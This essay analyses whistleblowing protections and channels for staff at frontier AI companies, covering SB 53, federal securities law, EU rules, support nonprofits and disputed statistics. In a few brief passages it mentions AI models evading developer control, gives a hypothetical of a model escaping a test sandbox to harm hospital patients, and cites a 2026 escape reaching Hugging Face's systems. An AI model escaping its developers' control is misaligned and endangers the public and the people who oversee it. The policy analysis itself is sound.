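In 2026 the institute gave Google 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. OpenAI's published text mentions this protection only in its EU rules, where it applies in limited circumstances. Google probably scored higher because the institute had no published policy to check Google's answer against, so outsiders cannot tell whether it deserves the 10.

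A panel of seven experts separately graded each company's governance. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral each an F. These grades also cover legal structures and treatment of critics. The institute wrote that Meta's reasonable policy scores were "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", referring to Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams.

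### What is known about use and trust

Anthropic has come closest to disclosing how staff use its channel. According to AIWI, it informally gave METR information about this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that METR asked only whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on, such as the published safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.

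This was a sensible question for a reviewer, because an internal complaint could have revealed that Anthropic had left out important evidence. But an answer would cover only one report and the material behind it, not how many people used the channel for other concerns, how Anthropic handled those concerns, or what happened to the people who reported them.

There is even less evidence about whether employees know these channels exist. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that many employees do not know their company's whistleblowing system exists "until it is too late", but it gave no sample size or percentage. Its interviews with insiders, including one with the person who felt uncomfortable asking about procedures, suggest that there are obstacles but do not show how common they are. Because AIWI supports whistleblowers, people who have had trouble with their company's channel may be more likely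 to contact AIWI.

The employees who talk to journalists are similarly unrepresentative. James Ball, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, wrote in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before approaching the media. This is good evidence that going to the press is usually a last resort, but weak evidence about how often channels fail, because an employee whose company fixed the problem has little reason to call a reporter.

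The institute's standard for a healthy reporting culture includes an anonymised staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries for the leading companies cite no such survey and rely mainly on lawsuits, resignations, leaks and press reports, which reveal some failures but can't measure trust. The institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic since its summer 2025 edition. That could mean the company treats staff who report concerns well, it settles complaints privately, or few people report anything.

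A count of reports would help only alongside other figures. Suppose two companies each receive ten reports in a year. At the first, 80 employees see something they should report, half of them know about the channel, and a quarter of those trust it enough to use it. At the second, 20 employees see a problem, all of them know about the channel, and half use it. The first company therefore hears about one problem in eight, and the second about half. Staff surveys on awareness of the channel and trust in it would help to tell such companies apart.

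The Future of Life Institute gave every company 0 for regularly measuring how well its reporting system works. None of the six regularly publishes figures on how many reports it receives, how many it substantiates, how long investigations take or how many people complain of retaliation after reporting. The institute says that large companies including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic could probably publish such figures with little extra work, because it already prepares a quarterly update on reported breaches for its board.

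## Legal protection, retaliation and the evidence from other industries

Employees who lose their jobs after using one of these channels can't rely on the company's policy alone. Whether the law helps them depends on what they reported, to whom, and where they work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Most of its statutes protect people who report particular kinds of illegal conduct, and the Right to Warn signatories complained that this leaves out AI risks that aren't yet regulated.

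### Which reports California protects

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, bars employers in every industry from retaliating against employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a federal, state or local law. The report can go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, quotes the rule in full.

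SB 53 made this older law more useful by giving AI companies new duties, whose breach employees can report. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The older law protects any California employee, whatever their job, who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of these rules. For example, it would cover an engineer who reported colleagues for skipping a test that the published framework required.

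This protection is only as broad as the framework, which the company writes. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that protecting reports of danger only when they involved a breach of company policy would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 creates a milder version of the same incentive, because each specific promise in a framework is one more that staff can report the company for breaking.

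For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects far fewer people. It protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide which. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists their removal among the late changes to the bill.

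The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to the definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

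- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition would not cover a model that seemed likely to cause 200 deaths in 200 separate incidents, or a cyberattack that a person directed, however large. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so staff who object to a military contract may get little help from this part of the law.

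Covered employees can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even in an emergency. It also doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the term may not include members of Congress. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect its whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but an employee who warned one of them about a danger that broke no law could not be sure of protection.

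### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

SB 53 requires large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to give covered employees a way to report these dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. Under section 1107.1, as published on Counsel Stack, the company must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

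The quarterly rule may be the most valuable part, because a director who has received a warning can't later claim ignorance of it. But the law requires only that the channel be "reasonable" and doesn't specify who should run it, so a company could have its own lawyers do it. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If the company opens the channel only to covered employees, it has fewer people to suspect.

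An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and their job, and have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who sues need only show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so.

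These rules matter because companies usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Under California law, she would first have to show that her objections counted as protected reports. Calling the launch unsafe for children would not be enough unless she reasonably believed the launch broke a law or met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic danger. The company would have to prove its explanation only if she showed that her objections were protected.

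The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. Damages from a lawsuit, and the internal documents it can expose, are a more serious deterrent.

### Digital Realty v. Somers

Federal securities law can offer whistleblowers money and protection, but people who report only to their employer can lose the protection. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, was fired after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He sued under the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act, but he had not told the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. AIWI now includes the ruling in its warnings to AI staff.

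Whether Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation can depend on when they report to the SEC. An employee who tells a manager on Monday, is fired on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Friday has reported too late for Dodd-Frank to protect them against that dismissal.

Such an employee may still have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects internal reports of some kinds of fraud. But it gives people only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, while Dodd-Frank lets them go straight to court, often years later, and claim double their lost pay. Sarbanes-Oxley also applies mainly to companies with publicly traded shares, so it covers staff at Google and Meta but would not cover most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic until those companies went public.

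Neither Act covers dangerous AI as such. The National Whistleblower Center says in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI employees can use Dodd-Frank when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company breaks securities law, for instance in how it markets its technology or seeks investment. An employee would be better protected when reporting that the company had lied to investors about a model's safety than when reporting that the model was unsafe.

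The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that these awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, far below earlier years. It also reports that the SEC has become less active in enforcing its rule against agreements that discourage people from contacting it. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI was based on that rule. Sayidali and colleagues report that only a year earlier the SEC had brought a record number of cases under the rule, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

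The Justice Department's award programme, which covers crimes, gives employees a reason to avoid reporting internally. The programme pays only for information that the government doesn't already have. A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can earn a presumption against prosecution. If it does so before the employee contacts the department, the employee may get no award.

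### A dangerous practice that no law may cover

Suppose a software engineer at an AI company in San Francisco finds a weakness in the sealed environment where colleagues test a model's hacking ability. The engineer fears that the model could escape, reach a hospital's computers and seriously harm perhaps a dozen patients. No law requires the company to fix the weakness, and its published safety framework doesn't mention it. The engineer warns a manager, then the attorney general, and the company fires the engineer for it.

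| Law | Why it may not help |
|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | The company has broken no law |
| SB 53's rule on dangers | The engineer isn't responsible for safety risks, and the expected harm is to fewer than 50 people |
| Dodd-Frank | Nobody has broken securities law, and the engineer did not contact the SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Nobody has defrauded shareholders |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | EU law doesn't govern the engineer's contract |

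The engineer could still sue for wrongful dismissal, and a good lawyer might find a law the company had broken, but nobody could promise this in advance.

It is also unclear, according to Sayidali and colleagues, whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government beforehand about the risk of the escape that reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

Small changes to the example would change the answer. If the engineer worked on the safety team and reasonably expected serious harm to 60 patients in one incident, SB 53 would apply. Working in another state could also help. Sayidali and colleagues say that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking and name New York as the exception, but Bullock and Arnold also cite an Illinois law that covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It makes little sense for protection to depend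 on whether the engineer expects harm to 12 patients or 60, especially since nobody can predict that precisely what an escaped model would do.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably protect this engineer. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill began with five co-sponsors from both parties and went to the Senate committee that handles labour law, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026 the bill was still in committee, and Policy Soup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed no hearings or other activity.

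Its supporters have also tried a faster route. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce anything not passed by then.

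The bill would protect people who reasonably believe that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 people, and the person reporting it would not have to identify a broken law. There is precedent for this, since federal employees have had protection on similar terms for decades and rail workers can report a hazardous safety condition. The bill would cover both internal and external reports, and would stop companies from enforcing non-disclosure agreements against whistleblowers or forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. The defence amendment would also protect contractors.

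Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps. First, a company could still ask staff to sign an agreement that it knew a court would not enforce. A US Government Accountability Office report found that such agreements discourage people who don't know they are unenforceable. Second, unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off, would get no protection. Third, the bill does not clearly address equity. An employee excluded from a share sale has not lost a job or rank, and a court might consider the value of unsold shares too speculative to count as a loss. One sentence would fix this omission, which is surprising after OpenAI's exit agreements.

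AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) also asks Congress to protect people who go public after other reporting has failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Koch, who runs AIWI, co-wrote the article on the three gaps, so these requests come from campaigners who want the strongest possible law. The bill also offers no financial awards, which seem to have encouraged whistleblowers in other industries.

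### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that workers with contracts under EU law would have this protection from August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, already had an online tool for whistleblowers. For some months, then, employees could report breaches of the AI Act to the office, but the directive did not protect them.

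The directive is broader than California law in several ways. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects family members who might face retaliation for a relative's report. The family protection would be useful in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

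Like section 1102.5, the directive applies only to reports about breaches of the law. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models, so ignoring a danger is more likely to be a breach in Europe than in California. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about such risks on reasonable grounds, even if the company has broken no rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, but Meta has not. Because the code is voluntary, an employee might not be able to sue a company that broke this promise.

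Few of the people who build frontier models have contracts under EU law. Most work in the United States, and Google DeepMind is based in London. British law gives whistleblowers fairly generous protection, however. Since the late 1990s it has protected workers who report a danger, even if nobody has broken the law, provided they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk and that reporting this is in the public interest.

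### What happened at companies in other industries

The largest study of internal reporting suggests that companies benefit when staff use it. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also provides Anthropic's anonymous channel. Stubben and Welch examined how companies' later outcomes varied with how much staff used the systems, allowing for differences such as company size.

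Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total. In a 2018 summary of earlier results for *Harvard Business Review*, Welch and Stubben wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth.

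These results are a good reason to distrust a company that boasts of receiving few reports, but they don't prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may have both staff who trust the hotline and managers who avoid trouble. Every company in the study also had a reporting system, so the study compared heavy use with light use rather than companies with and without a system. AIWI's claim that well-structured reporting systems reduce misconduct goes beyond this evidence. A fall in lawsuits is also a poor measure of AI safety, because a dangerous model may produce no lawsuit until it has hurt someone.

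The evidence on what happens to people who speak up is much less encouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different duties.

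That figure describes a few dozen people at most, all of whom exposed a major scandal at a large company and were publicly identified, so it doesn't show that 82% of all whistleblowers suffer retaliation. It also rests largely on the whistleblowers' own accounts. It is better evidence about an AI researcher who publicly accuses an employer of a serious cover-up than about one who emails the compliance team.

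Dyck and colleagues also found that financial awards seem to encourage employees to reveal fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large and suggests that a law without awards, such as the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, may bring forward fewer people than a law with them. A researcher with millions of dollars in unsold shares would have even more to lose than most of the employees in this study.

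### Two figures about internal reporting

In its article on Anthropic's policy, AIWI uses two statistics to show why the quality of internal channels matters. It says that people had first reported internally in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases "documented by the SEC".

The first figure comes from the SEC's annual report to Congress on its whistleblower programme. It covers only award recipients who were insiders at the company concerned. It also includes those who had not reported the problem internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. The share who reported it internally may therefore be below 75%.

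The second figure is harder to trace because AIWI has given two sources for it. It first cited the SEC. A month later, it gave the figure as "over 90%" of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws and credited research by Stephen Kohn and colleagues. Kohn is a lawyer who represents SEC whistleblowers and leads the National Whistleblower Center. The later version is more plausible, because employees generally take retaliation claims to the courts or the Labor Department rather than the SEC. If it is right, the figure comes from a count of legal cases by a lawyer in the field and is not an official statistic.

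Someone who read the two figures together could easily conclude that internal reporting is extremely dangerous. Internal reporters make up 75% of one group and 95% of the other, and everyone else makes up 25% and 5%. If the groups were comparable, the relative risk would be:

(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

Internal reporters would then be about 6.3 times as likely to suffer retaliation. Using Kohn's 90% instead of 95% lowers that ratio to 3. The estimate deserves little confidence when it halves because two articles by the same organisation give different figures, and the comparison also has more serious problems.

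Estimating the risk would require knowing how many of all the people who reported wrongdoing did so internally. Award recipients are a tiny and unusual part of that group. They went to the SEC, their information led to penalties of more than $1 million, and they won a claim for a share of the money. The 75% figure excludes people who reported internally and saw the problem fixed, because they had no reason to contact the SEC. It also excludes those who reported only internally and lost their jobs, though they may well appear among the retaliation cases.

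Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 950 of them internally and 50 only to a regulator, and that one in ten of each group suffers retaliation. There will be 95 cases among the internal reporters and five among the others. Internal reporters then make up 95% of retaliation cases even though both groups face exactly the same risk. The estimate depends heavily on the share who report internally:

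| Share of all reporters who report internally | Relative risk if they are 95% of retaliation cases | Relative risk if they are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The groups also overlap, because an award recipient who first told a manager also told the SEC. The 75% figure therefore separates people who did both from people who went only to the SEC. Legal cases are also a selective record, because some victims settle privately or never sue, and the Digital Realty ruling changed which internal reporters could bring a Dodd-Frank claim.

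Internal reporting may still be riskier. A manager can't punish someone for a report the manager doesn't know about, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. But an anonymous internal hotline would provide some of the same safety, so part of any difference may come from anonymity. To measure the rest, researchers would have to follow everyone who reported a concern at the same set of companies and count the retaliation for each reporting route.

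The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department. The better arguments for this advice are that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and that Dodd-Frank doesn't protect people who report only internally. The second argument applies to securities violations. If a covered employee at a California AI company reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 gives them the same protection whether they tell a manager or the attorney general.

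## Guides, legal help and advice for individual employees

Employees often don't know which of these laws would protect them, and if they asked the company's lawyers, they would reveal that they are worried. Several nonprofits now offer free advice, independent lawyers or money. The few figures they publish suggest they help only a small number of AI company staff.

### Where employees can find help

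AIWI's *Contact Hub* is probably the easiest place to start. It is a directory of seven outside organisations, including Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and Protect, which advises on about 3,000 British cases a year. AIWI helps people choose an organisation but asks them not to describe their concern. Conversations with AIWI are not legally privileged, so they could be disclosed in a later court case.

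AIWI's "defence grants" are also a directory, since AIWI doesn't award the money itself. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations that provide free, legally privileged advice and decide for themselves whom to fund:

- **Psst.org** supports people in technology companies and government. It can pay for legal costs, security, mental health care and living expenses during a case.
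- **The Signals Network** works in many industries, often with people who have spoken to journalists. It offers similar help, as well as safe housing.
- **LASST** funds only legal costs, and only for US cases about AI safety. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* listed the fund as inactive in April 2026, which conflicts with AIWI's page, so employees should check before relying on it.

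Psst also tries to help people who don't want to be the first to speak. Employees can leave an encrypted account of their concern in its "Safe", and Psst looks for others with similar concerns. Employees whose concerns match can then approach a regulator or journalist together. According to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), Psst's staff were matching employees themselves while the organisation developed an algorithm to do it.

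Matching works best when many people know about a problem. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of using the Safe. If 100 people know, the chance that at least two use it is about 60%. If only ten know, it is less than 2%. The Safe is therefore least likely to help with closely guarded secrets, and Jones reports that companies are increasingly restricting what each employee can see.

*How to Stay Healthy and Well* is a survival guide for people who fear retaliation from a frontier AI company. Its author, who says the leader of one such company made a veiled threat against them, later co-founded More Light, a nonprofit for people in similar situations. Much of the guide's advice is sensible, such as using hardware security keys, seeing a licensed therapist and staying in touch with old friends. It also advises getting written confirmation that a law firm has no conflict of interest before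 telling it anything sensitive. The author says several firms turned them down because an executive had already consulted those firms.

Some of the guide's other advice seems excessive for most employees, such as moving away temporarily or hiring bodyguards for more than $1,000 a day. The guide also hints at foul play in the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, which San Francisco's medical examiner ruled a suicide. A frightened employee might reasonably conclude that silence is safer.

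### How Third Opinion works

Some employees first need to know whether their worry is justified. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched a service for them in December 2024. *Launching Third Opinion* explains that the idea came from conversations with more than 50 people in the field, and that a former insider at a frontier AI company helped develop it.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the process:

1. The employee writes a question that leaves out confidential facts and anything that could identify them or their employer.
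2. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where users are connecting from. They must log back in to check for replies, because the service doesn't store email addresses.
3. AIWI helps to reword the question, usually in an anonymous call, and agrees with the employee on which independent experts to approach.
4. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
5. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions, then deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

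Rewording the question protects the secret. In AIWI's example, an employee worried that their company doesn't publish its model evaluations first asks whether "my lab" should publish them. The final version asks what should determine whether any company publishes them, and what leading companies have done in the past. The experts describe a general standard, and the employee applies it to facts that only they know.

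This works well for questions about what is normal, but less well when the answer depends on technical details. The launch post suggests that someone at OpenAI could have asked which non-disparagement terms were standard and which might be illegal. An engineer could likewise learn when it is acceptable to skip a safety test, but the experts couldn't judge whether skipping a particular test was safe. Adding details would improve the answer but make the engineer easier to identify.

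Answers can take several weeks, which is too slow if the company plans to release the model in ten days. AIWI also acknowledges that a court could force it to hand over conversations it hasn't yet deleted. For a serious concern, a lawyer may be a better intermediary, because lawyers can consult technical experts under legal privilege.

### Whether to see a lawyer first

AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. Later, in announcing its case collection, it recommended getting legal and expert advice "even before raising anything internally". The Signals Network recommends seeing a lawyer as early as possible. The survival guide, which mostly concerns people whose company has already turned against them, also treats finding a good lawyer as crucial. Psst advises people to consider avoiding human resources hotlines, according to the Global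 Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

OpenAI, by contrast, prefers everyday discussion of safety concerns. Jones also argues for strong internal channels, which could resolve problems before employees need to become whistleblowers.

An employee with a serious concern is better off seeing a lawyer before telling a manager, because they can still tell the manager afterwards. A report to a manager can't be taken back, and the law may not protect it. The first consultation with a lawyer can be free and anonymous. These organisations provide or recommend lawyers, so they have some interest in giving this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

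The advice to see a lawyer first would be harmful if people applied it to every disagreement. A researcher who thinks an experiment needs more data should say so in the next meeting. If everyone with a doubt about safety saw a lawyer first, managers would hear fewer doubts, and hear them later. There may also be no time to consult a lawyer when a danger could hurt someone within hours.

AIWI suggests asking whether senior managers already know about the problem and whether fixing it would serve their interests, which is a good way to distinguish mistakes from deliberate decisions. Telling managers about a failed safeguard may be the fastest way to get it repaired if they don't know about the failure, but if they chose to remove the safeguard, an internal report may mainly show them who objects.

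The guides disagree more sharply about evidence. The survival guide describes how its author gave an encrypted archive to some people and the password to others, so that the information would survive if anything happened to the author. AIWI advises against spreading knowledge of a case widely. AIWI's advice is safer for most employees, because the laws that protect reports to a manager or regulator may not protect someone who gives company documents to friends. The survival guide does recommend asking a lawyer about data protection obligations.

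### How many people use these services

| Service | Published figures on use |
|---|---|
| AIWI's Contact Hub | None known |
| AIWI's list of defence grants | None known, including the number or value of grants |
| Third Opinion | None known, including the number of questions |
| Psst | About 100 requests in its first year, 55 people using the Safe and at least one match |
| The Signals Network | 556 requests and 79 people supported in 2025 |
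| LASST | No grant total known |
| More Light | None known |

Psst's figures, which GIJN reported, combine technology workers with government employees. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. Psst's known cases include Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp who sued Meta over alleged security flaws, and a Microsoft employee who exposed the company's AI contracts with oil companies. Neither case was about the dangers of a frontier model.

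The Signals Network's support has not kept pace with demand. It supported 40 of the 151 people who asked for help in 2024, or 26%, according to slides by its director, Halgand-Mishra (2025). Its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) shows that it supported twice as many people in 2025, but only 14% of those who asked. Some of the people it did not support may have needed only a referral or had cases outside its remit. It received another 220 requests in the first three months of 2026, according to its *This is a wake up call* (2026).

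Few of these people seem to work in AI. Technology, including AI, made up 11% of the 2025 cases, according to The Signals Network's *2025 in focus*, which would be about nine people. In an earlier year, a third of roughly 40 cases were in technology, or about 13 people, according to AIWI's directory. The two figures may use different definitions, but neither is evidence that AI company staff are behind the surge in requests.

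Money is also limited. The Signals Network budgeted $105,000 for its whistleblower protection programme in the year to June 2026, not counting staff and consultants. AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000. The programme's budget would cover about five cases at the low end of that range or half of one at the high end, so it probably depends heavily on lawyers who work for free.

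Confidentiality makes it hard for any of these services to show success. Only one of the 79 people The Signals Network supported in 2025 became publicly known, and she had worked for a California sheriff's office. The organisation also considers it a good outcome when someone understands the risks and decides not to report. Third Opinion may help an employee discover that a worry was unfounded, but nobody outside would know, and AIWI deletes the conversation.

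Confidentiality doesn't explain the lack of basic totals, though. AIWI wouldn't identify anyone by publishing the number of questions Third Opinion has answered, and Psst and The Signals Network publish the number of requests they receive. Outcomes are more sensitive, but the services could publish figures that combine several years and leave out company names.

### AIWI's collection of 22 cases

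AIWI has published 22 whistleblowing cases to show insiders what happened to others who spoke up. AIWI's *Case Studies* has six cases with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous sources. AIWI reports that all six named cases had an "impact" on the company:

| Named whistleblower | Concern | Result that AIWI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen | Facebook concealed harm caused by its products | Influence on EU and British laws |
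| Lukasz Krupski | Safety of Tesla's driver-assistance software | Contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Jack Poulson | A censored Google search engine for China | Contributed to Google ending the project |
| Timnit Gebru | Google blocked research on AI risks | Changes to Google's AI ethics work |
| Shane Jones | Violent and sexual images from a Microsoft tool | New safety features |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI's exit agreements | Changes to company policy and influence on legislation |

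These results are substantial, but they don't show how often whistleblowing works. AIWI found more than 70 cases and has published only six with names, all of them successes. The success rate among 70 cases could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the others brought any change, to 100%, if all of them did.

AIWI says it chose the 22 because they involved AI safety or frontier AI companies, so the selection didn't necessarily favour successful cases. Unpublicised cases could lower the success rate much further. If another 630 employees had raised concerns that never became public and led to no change, there would be six successes among 700 attempts, a rate of less than 1%.

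AIWI also counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact. Whistleblowers well known enough to appear in the collection have almost certainly attracted some scrutiny, so a result of 100% was almost inevitable. Some of the stronger claims also need qualifying. AIWI says Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act, but the European Commission proposed that law in December 2020, before Haugen went public in 2021. Her testimony may have strengthened the law or helped it pass, but it did not prompt the proposal.

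The anonymous cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, drawn from 30 reported between March 2025 and February 2026, are even harder to judge. In the clearest success, Meta revised its chatbot rules after Reuters revealed that the rules allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Several other entries list only bad publicity as the result. The entry on Meta's disappointing Llama 4 model lists about 600 layoffs and the hiring of a new AI chief, but Meta might well have made these changes without any leak.

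Some of the 16 aren't whistleblowing in the usual sense. They include delays to a data centre project and departures from xAI, and the sources for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon included government officials. AIWI says that anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. But the six named cases are only those it chose to publish, so this comparison can't show that anonymous reporting has become more common.

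The collection is more useful for showing employees the risks of speaking up. Krupski won two legal cases but received only about £10,000 and was still unemployed. Shane Jones stayed at Microsoft, and three of the six founded organisations. Even these outcomes may be better than is typical, because someone who starts a nonprofit is easier to find than someone who quietly leaves the industry.

### 80,000 Hours' advice on taking these jobs

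Some people look for advice before they join a frontier AI company. 80,000 Hours updated its guidance on these companies in 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned. It concluded that working at one is sometimes a good idea and sometimes a bad one. It drew on three surveys of people it considered experts.

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, governance and security are among the best ways to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because staff can use better models and influence what the company does. It expects most other jobs to speed up the development of dangerous systems. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, including sales, marketing and operations as well as research on larger models.

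To limit the harm, 80,000 Hours suggests that applicants investigate the company as well as the job and discuss the decision with others. It advises employees to keep checking whether their work is harmful and to be willing to leave if it is. It warns that colleagues may gradually persuade them to take the risks less seriously, and that high pay and unvested shares can make leaving harder. It also suggests that employees can act as part of the company's conscience, but says this shouldn't be a big reason to join.

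Critics object that this advice still sends talented people to companies that may be endangering everyone. 80,000 Hours partly concedes this. It rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, because whoever gets the offer is probably better at it than the next candidate. By the same reasoning, a good recruit strengthens the company. Even safety research can make a model more useful and easier to sell.

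The criticism is strongest when people take a safety job and later move to work on capabilities, or when they lend the company credibility without changing its decisions. It is weaker for security work, since a stolen model could be dangerous whoever built it. It is unclear how many people have taken, refused or left such jobs because of the advice, so nobody can say whether its overall effect has been good.

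### Whether conversations change researchers' minds

Vael Gates made the best-known attempt to measure whether talking to AI researchers changes anything, interviewing 97 of them about AI risk in early 2022. The interviews lasted up to about an hour and included arguments for why advanced AI might be dangerous. In a follow-up some months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

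If those answers are accurate, individual conversations are far more effective than the hypothetical campaign described at the start, in which 2% of the people reached took action, but they take much more time. The follow-up relied on people's own reports to someone who had spent an hour with them. It also had no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds anyway as AI improved. Most worked outside the frontier AI companies, so they had less money and status at stake than the staff campaigners now want to reach.

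No newer study appears to have followed frontier AI company employees in this way. AIWI has surveyed some of them and reports that 100% were not confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. Its summary doesn't include the sample size. If only ten people answered, the result would be compatible with a true figure as low as about 74%, even if AIWI had chosen them at random. The survey also measured opinions only once, so it can't show whether a guide or conversation changed them.

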